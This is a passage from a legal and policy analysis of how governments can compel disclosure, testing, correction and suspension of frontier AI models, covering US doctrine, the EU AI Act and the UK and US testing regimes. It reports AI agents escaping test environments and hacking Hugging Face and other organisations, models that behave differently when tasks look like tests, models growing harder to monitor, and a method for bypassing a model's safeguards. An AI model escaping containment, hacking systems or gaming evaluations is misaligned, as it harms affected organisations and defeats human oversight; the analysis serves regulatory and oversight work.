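The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

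Two California laws failed on that ground in 2024. One made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other made online businesses assess how their services might harm children. In both cases a federal appeals court found that the companies would probably win, because the state was making them give opinions on contested matters. California later agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting duties in the first law.

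A developer could make the same complaint about a duty to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk. The state would have a good reply, because a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network has more to do with product safety than with opinions. But the answer is less certain for subjects such as political persuasion, where the danger comes from the content of the model's output.

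The safest duties are to report facts, such as which tests a developer ran, the results, and when an incident occurred. A legislature can also require a developer to publish its own safety policy without dictating its conclusions, which is roughly what California did in SB 53. If officials need a developer's candid opinion about risk, the statute should require the developer to give it to the regulator in confidence. Developers could still challenge that duty, but it interferes less with what they tell the public. Drafters should put factual and evaluative duties in separate clauses, so that a court can strike down one and leave the other.

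### Demands and inspections

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises, but demands for documents are fairly safe from challenge. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have enforced them if the agency has authority to investigate, the demand is reasonably specific and the material is relevant.

Surprise inspections are harder to defend. Los Angeles let police read hotel guest registers on the spot and made it a crime for a hotel to refuse. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The government can inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant, but the Court counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile scrapyards. Frontier AI has no comparable history of close regulation.

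An inspector who wants to enter without consent can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a crime. The agency only has to show that the inspection follows a reasonable plan. The bigger risk for the regulator is that a company will delete records while it contests a demand for them, so the statute should require the company to preserve them as soon as it receives the demand. The statute should also let officials act immediately if waiting would endanger lives.

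### The clause redrafted

With these answers added, the single sentence becomes something like this. The definition of a catastrophe follows the FRONTIER Act, but the other numbers are illustrative.

1. *Purpose.* The agency shall reduce the risk that a covered model will contribute materially to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.
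2. *Orders.* If the agency finds in writing, on the evidence, that a covered model presents a significant risk of a catastrophe, it may order the developer to test the model, fix a stated fault, restrict access to the model, or suspend its training or use. The agency shall choose the least burdensome of these measures that would adequately reduce the risk.
3. *Time limits.* An order to restrict or suspend lasts up to 60 days. The agency may renew it once, after a hearing. Only a court may extend it further.
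4. *Definitions.* The agency may define "covered model" by regulation, using a training threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and may add a less heavily trained model if tests show comparable capabilities.
5. *Private testers.* A licensed organization may test a model and recommend an order. Only the agency may issue one.
6. *Information.* The agency may demand relevant records in writing. The developer shall preserve them and may ask a court to narrow the demand before any penalty applies. Officials need consent or a warrant to enter premises, unless delay would endanger life.
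7. *Publication.* The agency may require a developer to publish factual test results, but not to endorse the agency's opinion of them.
8. *Penalties.* The agency may propose a civil penalty and sue for it in its own name. The developer owes nothing until the agency proves the violation in federal court, before a jury if either side asks for one.

Paragraph 2 matters most because it lists the drastic powers. If legislators left out "suspend" to win votes, the agency would have to rely on a general phrase for that power, which courts would probably not uphold after the eviction and tariff cases. A court would also be less willing to infer a strong power if the list contained only mild ones.

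Under the redraft, the agency would have to return to Congress if a model caused a danger that none of the four measures could reduce. Requiring evidence of significant risk could also delay action against a model that officials had not yet been able to test, so the agency needs the power to order a test on weaker evidence than a suspension requires. A drafter could add that power in a separate sentence.

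### The European rules

EU law also limits delegation, but draws the lines in different places. In the 1950s the High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, let private bodies run a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the payments they demanded. The Court of Justice ruled in Meroni's favour in 1958, holding that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to supervision, but not a wide discretion to make policy.

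For decades, lawyers thought *Meroni* tightly limited EU agencies too. The Court loosened that limit in January 2014 (case C-270/12). After the financial crisis, EU legislators had let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling, in which traders bet that a price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only against threats to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with them adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months, and courts could check its decisions.

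The AI Office's current powers do not depend on this precedent, because the Commission takes the binding decisions. The ruling would matter if legislators moved the office into a separate agency to keep it away from trade negotiations. Giving such an agency the power to take "measures necessary to prevent catastrophic risk" would be risky, because the agency would decide both what counts as a catastrophic risk and how to respond. The redrafted paragraphs on orders and time limits look much more like the power that ESMA kept.

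Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can let the European Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because the rules involved political choices and could seriously affect people's rights, which meant that only the legislature could adopt them.

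The AI Act's compute threshold probably counts as non-essential, because the Act itself defines high-impact capabilities and uses the threshold as evidence that a model has them. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would change what counts as evidence. If the Commission used the same power to regulate models for an entirely new kind of harm, a developer could argue that it had taken over the legislature's job.

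### Democratic control or disabled regulators

Supporters of the American doctrines want elected legislators to make the big decisions in public. Their case became stronger after *Slaughter* gave the president control over the agencies that use delegated powers. Jacob Sullum argues in Reason's *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026) that courts can still restrain those agencies through nondelegation, major questions, independent interpretation and jury trials, and Gorsuch likewise wrote that the Court has "no shortage of tools".

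Trump raised one set of duties on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day, under a law that does not mention tariffs. A president with an equally vague power over "catastrophic risk" could suspend one developer's model and spare a rival that had donated to the president's campaign. The suspended developer would struggle to prove favouritism, because the statute would contain no standard that a court could use to compare the two decisions.

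Kagan made the strongest argument on the other side in her *West Virginia* dissent. Congress delegates broadly, she wrote, because it knows it cannot foresee every problem and wants agencies to be able to respond to new and large ones. Few legislators in 2024 would have thought to write a clause about AI agents that break out of a test and hack other organisations. If courts require Congress to have named the response, the agency must wait for a new law, and Congress has still not passed one on frontier models. In the meantime, the developers, who are no more elected than the agency's officials, decide how much risk to take.

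Each argument is right about a different kind of statute. The doctrines can disable an agency that has only old laws to work with, and the supporters' advice to go back to Congress often means that nothing happens. They are a much smaller obstacle to a legislature writing a new law, which can draft around each of them. It is still hard to predict how a court would treat an AI order because, as Sarinsky observes, the justices who favour a stronger major questions doctrine mostly voted to uphold the tariffs, while those who favour a weak one or none voted against them. A developer could use that uncertainty to delay an order until the model is no longer in use.

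Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency powers invite abuse but rejects his remedy. Congress could instead add a catch-all power with a time limit. The agency could take a measure not on the list for 30 days if it published its reasons, and the measure would lapse unless Congress passed a law to continue it. Under the tariff law, by contrast, Congress needed a veto-proof majority to stop a president who wanted to continue. The catch-all would let the agency act on a danger that nobody had foreseen. A court might still narrow it, but the time limit would make it easier to defend than the original clause.

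## Compelling disclosure and access to models

To order a change or seek a penalty, a regulator has to show what the developer did. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and a company that can choose what to hand over is unlikely to volunteer proof that it broke the law.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. In 2014 American researchers reported far higher emissions on the road. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted the deception in September 2015 only after officials had threatened not to approve its new diesel models. The officials needed an independent test to suspect the company and legal power to make it tell the truth. An AI regulator needs both too, since some language models also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

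### What each kind of evidence reveals

| What officials demand | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, known risks, and who approved a release | Anything nobody wrote down, and practice that departs from policy |
| Test results | Abilities and failures that the company measured | Tests that the company never ran or left out |
| Incident reports | Failures that the company noticed | Failures that it overlooked, and often the cause |
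| Access through an interface | How the model answers the officials' own questions | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Source code | How the training and monitoring software works | What the model learned |
| Weights | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | How the company uses the model |
| Internal logs | What an agent or employee did, and when | Events that nobody recorded or that someone deleted |
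| Staff interviews | Doubts, reasons and unwritten habits | Whatever staff forget or are afraid to tell |

Officials can send questions to a model and read its answers through an interface called an API. This costs the developer little and exposes few secrets. But the public version usually refuses dangerous requests, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal, so officials learn more from a version that doesn't refuse. They learn the most from access to the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because they can then retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability appears. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who see only questions and answers will miss problems that testers with deeper access can find.

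Deeper access also creates a security risk. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so a regulator that keeps copies becomes a target for thieves. Officials can avoid keeping copies by testing on the developer's machines, but the developer may then be able to monitor the tests.

The evidence officials need also depends on the question. Testing a model in October can show what it is able to do, but to find out what one of its agents did in July, officials need to see the logs and talk to the people who were on duty.

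### Article 91: documents and answers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. This power is broad enough to cover test results and logs. The Commission can act on its own initiative or on a reasoned request from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. National authorities may also ask the Commission to use the power.

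The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider about what information it holds. The written request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Refusing or misleading the Commission is an offence in itself, so officials don't have to prove that the model was unsafe or that the provider broke any other duty. EU merger control has a similar offence. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading answers about its takeover of WhatsApp, but left the merger in place. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, and the Commission found that Facebook staff had known this was possible.

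In competition cases, the EU's courts let the Commission demand facts and documents but not an admission of guilt. AI developers would probably have the same protection.

The risk a developer takes by staying silent is less clear. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that the AI Office's first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be penalized for answering a simple request misleadingly, but not for ignoring it. Only a formal decision makes an answer compulsory. The AI Act draws no such distinction and lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described a two-step process, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can fine the company only if it ignores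 both. If so, a developer could gain several weeks by not answering the first.

Articles 91 and 92 include no express power to interview staff or enter premises. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission both powers over large online platforms, although people can decline an interview. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is a partial substitute. Mätzler says the office launched it alongside a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models.

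### Article 92: testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board of member states. It can do this to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. For the most advanced models, it may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office can start that kind of investigation without first finding the provider's documents inadequate, which could save weeks if a model looked dangerous.

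Before asking for access, the office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. This helps officials who don't yet know what to ask for, but it also gives the provider time to prepare. The offence of misleading officials also seems to cover only answers to formal requests, so officials should repeat in writing any question whose answer they intend to rely on.

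The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies what this access includes. Officials can ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, such as a connection too slow to run the tests.

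The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could learn which dangers the evaluators were looking for and train the model to pass those tests.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission may choose them through an open call or appoint them directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might leave too few experts to choose from, since many people able to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. Providers can object that an expert isn't independent, but they can't veto the appointment.

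The Commission can use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings, so it can investigate a company without first accusing it.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had its first chance to use the powers almost immediately. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had left a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations. EU officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so officials were still relying on the companies' goodwill.

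On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that week that this was the first use of the new powers. The requests to these companies concerned copyright, and some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

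Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August, but she said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview and had also mentioned several Chinese firms.

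Press accounts leave some doubt about when the two companies received their requests. Stanciuc dates them to October. But in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August questions, so she may have meant the earlier round. The general questions about security certainly began on 24 August, and questions about the breaches themselves probably followed in October or November. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November relays a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

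The AI Office sent its requests because it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The companies had been fairly open by then, reporting the breaches and handing over documents, but they had still decided what to include.

Alongside its questions, the Commission publicly warned AI providers. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier told them to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

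In early December, with formal proceedings reportedly near, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had apparently not yet used Article 92 to test either company's models. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had not announced any conclusion about the breaches.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers the breaches, which happened during testing, before the companies had released the models in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it is unclear whether that exemption applies here.

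Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought that legislators had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

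Other parts of the text support this view. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The Act's definition of such a model, reproduced by Springlex, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exemption is also sensible because developers find dangerous behaviour by testing for it, and they may test less if they risk a fine whenever a test goes wrong.

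An anonymous Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Bot Mutiny.

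The comparison explains why the public would want the law to apply, but it doesn't fit the wording well. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an agent that breaks into someone's computers has not been supplied to them. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so applying it to an accidental escape would stretch its meaning.

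The Commission has a better argument under the duty to manage risk. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which suggests that legislators wanted oversight to begin before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe, so both have these duties for at least some of their models. If their released models had the same weak security as their test models, the Commission could base its case on the released ones. The companies would have a strong defence if the weakness affected only an unreleased model.

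The exemption is a weaker reason for refusing to answer questions, because the Commission needs to know how a company tests and secures its models in order to judge the released ones. A company that refused anyway could challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled on the exemption.

A drafter can avoid the dispute by limiting the exemption to work that stays under the developer's control. The clause could end the exemption when a model gains access to a computer system without the system owner's permission. Developers could still test as aggressively as they liked on their own machines.

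### Access by agreement

Britain relies on developers' consent for access to their models. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory power to demand access. It still tests leading models, some before release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the company had made changes in response.

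Companies have reasons to agree to such tests. Some of the institute's staff can find faults that a developer missed, and the institute cannot fine the company for them. A developer may therefore share more with the institute than with an enforcer. For the work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed.

The developer still decides which model to share, when and for how long. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed that governments should test their new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. The institute could keep asking or complain publicly, but it could not order them to provide access. A body in that position also has to consider whether a developer might respond to a harsh public report by withholding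 its next model.

The EU was in the same position until August 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic had shown its Mythos model, which is good at finding weaknesses in software, to a limited group of companies and researchers. OpenAI then offered the EU access to its own technology for cyber defence. The Commission had "good exchanges" with Anthropic but was not ready to speculate about access, Regnier said in a briefing reported by KFGO, an American radio station. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that Anthropic's cooperation was harder to get than OpenAI's. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and quoted Virkkunen's assurance that access would become mandatory from August where necessary.

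The United States also relies on consent. Akin Gump notes that an early draft of President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its release, but the final version allows up to 30. Officials may also help choose which operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, get early access so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

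The order covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. If a developer declines to take part, the order gives the government no power to stop the release. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, compelled developers to report their safety tests but did not ask for the models themselves.

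On 14 October, after the summer's breaches, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relayed. These are binding requests for documents, which the FTC can ask a court to enforce. But the FTC's questions must relate to competition or consumer protection, such as whether a company deceived its customers. A developer that had been honest about a dangerous model might not have broken any law the FTC enforces.

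Voluntary testing is worth keeping even where a regulator has legal powers. Testers can use it for research, and developers can get help with a problem before it leads to an enforcement case. A legislature could keep a testing institute like Britain's separate from the enforcer, so that companies keep talking to it, and give the enforcer its own right to demand a test.

### A test for drafters

Suppose a developer finishes training a dangerous model in March, lets its own staff use it from April and plans to release it in June. A drafter can check a bill by asking whether the regulator could learn of the model before June without relying on the company's goodwill.

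In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the conditions for systemic risk, so the AI Office should learn of the model by March at the latest. Officials could then ask for documents. But if they demanded the model itself in April, the developer could cite the research exemption, and a court might not rule on that before June.

In California and New York, a developer's quarterly summary of internal risks could arrive after the model's release, and neither state's law gives officials a right to test the model. Under the US executive order, federal officials would see the model if the developer chose to offer it. In Britain, the institute would need the developer's agreement for access.

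A bill that passes the test would require developers to give notice when a large training run begins and give officials a right of access to the model from its first internal use. It would also let officials demand logs and interview staff, since documents and model tests won't show everything that happened inside the company.

The regulator needs other sources of information too, because a developer that hides a model will not send notice of it. Employees can report it if the law protects them from dismissal. Few developers own all the computers they use, so the law could also require data-centre operators to report very large training runs. An operator would not know what the model could do, but officials would learn from its report which developer to question.

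## Compelling changes to a model and stopping its use

Once officials have evidence that a model is dangerous, they need legal power to have it changed or switched off. A statute can provide for anything from a binding promise by the developer to a ban on releasing any model without permission. Milder orders are easier to defend in court, but they work slowly or depend on the developer's good faith. The strongest orders can cut off millions of users within hours, including people who were using the model to prevent harm.

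### The orders in Article 93

The EU AI Act contains most of the usual orders, mainly in Article 93. It has no separate emergency order and no system of prior approval for general-purpose models, so the table's examples of those come from California's rules for driverless cars.

| Order | What triggers it | How much must be proved | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
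| Binding commitment (EU) | The developer of a model with systemic risk offers it during talks | No breach | Commission | As long as the decision provides | EU courts |
| Corrective order (EU) | A breach of certain duties, or a systemic risk | For a systemic risk, "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Commission | Until the developer complies | EU courts |
| Restriction (EU) | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | No specific standard | Commission | No stated limit | EU courts |
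| Withdrawal or recall (EU) | The same test as for a restriction | No specific standard | Commission | No stated limit | EU courts |
| Emergency suspension (California) | An unreasonable risk to the public | The department's own finding, before any hearing | Department of Motor Vehicles | No set time | A hearing on request, then the courts |
| Prior approval (California) | A company wants to start a service | The company must show that it meets the safety rules | Department of Motor Vehicles | Until the permit ends or the department suspends it | The courts |

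A commitment is the mildest of these options. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets a company settle a case without a finding that it broke the rules. The Commission gets a change without years of litigation, and the developer avoids a finding that its customers could use to sue it.

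Closing the case also removes some of the pressure to keep the promise. In 2009 Microsoft settled a competition case by promising to show European Windows users a screen offering rival web browsers. An update left the screen out from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million users did not see it. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports of compliance. Competition law expressly lets the Commission reopen a case when a company breaks its commitments, but Article 93 has no such clause. A commitment about one AI model may also have little effect once the developer replaces that model. The decision should therefore cover successor models, set a review date and name someone other than the developer to check compliance.

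If a developer offers nothing, the Commission can order a correction. In the text the European Commission publishes, Article 93 lets it order measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. Oddly, this power leaves out the Article 55 duties on systemic risk and security. To order a fix for a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model under Article 92 and find serious and substantiated concern.

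The Commission does not need an evaluation before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a model. Read literally, the Act makes it easier to remove a model from the market than to order its repair. EU judges would probably reject that result, since they expect the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that works. A drafter should still avoid the problem by requiring more proof for stronger orders.

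According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with the Act. An order to comply before then would be premature for most of these models.

The Act is least clear about emergencies. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in EU product law, under which an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards, but the Act doesn't specify how much evidence this requires. The Digital Services Act is clearer, because it lets the Commission impose temporary measures on a large platform after a preliminary finding that the platform broke the rules. By early December 2026, the Commission had not yet tested any of these provisions on an AI developer.

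### Prior approval

Under Article 93, a model usually stays in use while officials build their case. If that takes three months, the developer earns three months of revenue and has little reason to answer questions quickly. Under prior approval, the developer cannot release the model until officials agree. It loses money every day it waits, so it wants to send complete answers. It also has to prove that the model is safe enough, whereas under Article 93 officials have to show that something is wrong.

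A regulator's power to keep a product off the market depends partly on what happens if officials do nothing. In 1960 an American company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the agency, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new medicine. An AI regulator with too few staff would let unsafe models through under the 1960 rule and delay safe ones under the 1962 rule.

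Whether officials should block a model depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the model will cause a disaster if the developer releases it, H the harm from that disaster, and B the benefit that people lose if officials block a safe model. Blocking is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/(B + H). If H is 99 times B, officials should block any model with more than a 1% chance of causing the disaster. If H is only four times B, the threshold rises to 20%.

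H should include only the harm that this model adds. If attackers can do the same with a rival's model, blocking this one prevents little harm. B grows with the length of the block, so a 30-day wait for tests is much easier to justify than an indefinite ban. B also includes lost protection, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them.

The case for prior approval is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The blogger adakonig points out in *The Wrong Lever* that an off-switch works only if a model's owner can revoke access. Once thousands of people have copies of the weights, no recall will get them all back, so officials have to act before release.

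Some developers want a version of prior approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for mandatory outside testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. This support is less persuasive than it looks because a large developer can wait for approval more easily than a start-up can.

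Reviewers can also miss a fault that someone finds soon after release. The think tank CEPA notes that American and British officials both reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its release in June 2026. The US government still restricted the model three days after launch. A regulator that approves models therefore also needs the power to suspend them.

American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the merger they generally have to persuade a judge. A similar AI law would give officials time to test each new model and require them to justify any longer delay.

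### How Cruise lost its permits

A regulator that licenses a company keeps leverage over it long after granting the licence. California requires a permit for driverless taxis, and in 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, travelling about 20 feet with the pedestrian still underneath. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at that meeting ended with the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose the later movement. Officials learned of it from another government agency. They received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after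 the crash.

The order to stop commercial service rested on two grounds, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second was probably easier to defend, because one crash is limited evidence about a whole fleet. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials. The firm concluded that Cruise had intended to play the whole video and that internet problems had probably disrupted some of the showings. It could not establish which version the DMV saw, but the staff who gave the briefings admitted they had not explained the dragging. SFist (2024) reported that the firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

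The suspension took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days, but a request would not have paused the order. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and required the company to satisfy the department that it had met the conditions for getting its permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, so it could work on the fault.

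Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, replaced senior managers and cut staff. Mathews (2024) reported in Fortune that GM executives said for more than a year that the taxis would soon return. On 10 December 2024, 413 days after the suspension order, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding them. GM cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the suspension was not the only cause. AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) mentions a $500,000 fine over the crash report, but the suspension did far more damage.

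Cruise could not operate without permits from the DMV, so the DMV didn't have to persuade a judge before suspending them. The same power could ruin a company that had done nothing wrong. A legislature that gives this power to an AI regulator should require a prompt hearing and set a deadline for deciding whether to lift the suspension.

### Export controls on two Claude models

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to similar effect. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected security partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so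 it switched both versions off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much that mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays David Sacks's account that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could produce the one exploit in the researchers' report. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. More than 100 security researchers objected that it was hampering their defensive work (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

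The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it rested on a 2018 export-control statute and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The department had used similar letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never treated access to a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users see only a model's answers and never receive its weights or code. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case when access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so no court ruled on the question.

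The order also lacked most of the protections a drafter would want. It set no standard of proof and no end date, and Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report misuse and coordinate releases with the government. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. The result resembles Article 93 commitments, except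 that the suspension came before the dialogue.

Other developers took notice. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now need government permission to release a frontier model. The law does not require this, because review under President Trump's June order is still voluntary. But Kessler reminded companies that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

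The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether officials can now switch off a model whenever someone finds one. A statute could settle this by specifying how severe a flaw must be before officials can act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate a method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the method. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide when to suspend a model, but should set the cut-off itself, since the companies would prefer a high one.

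### Where an order can reach

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic is an American company with staff and assets in the United States. A regulator can compel a company only if the company has customers, property, employees, computers or something similar within the regulator's reach.

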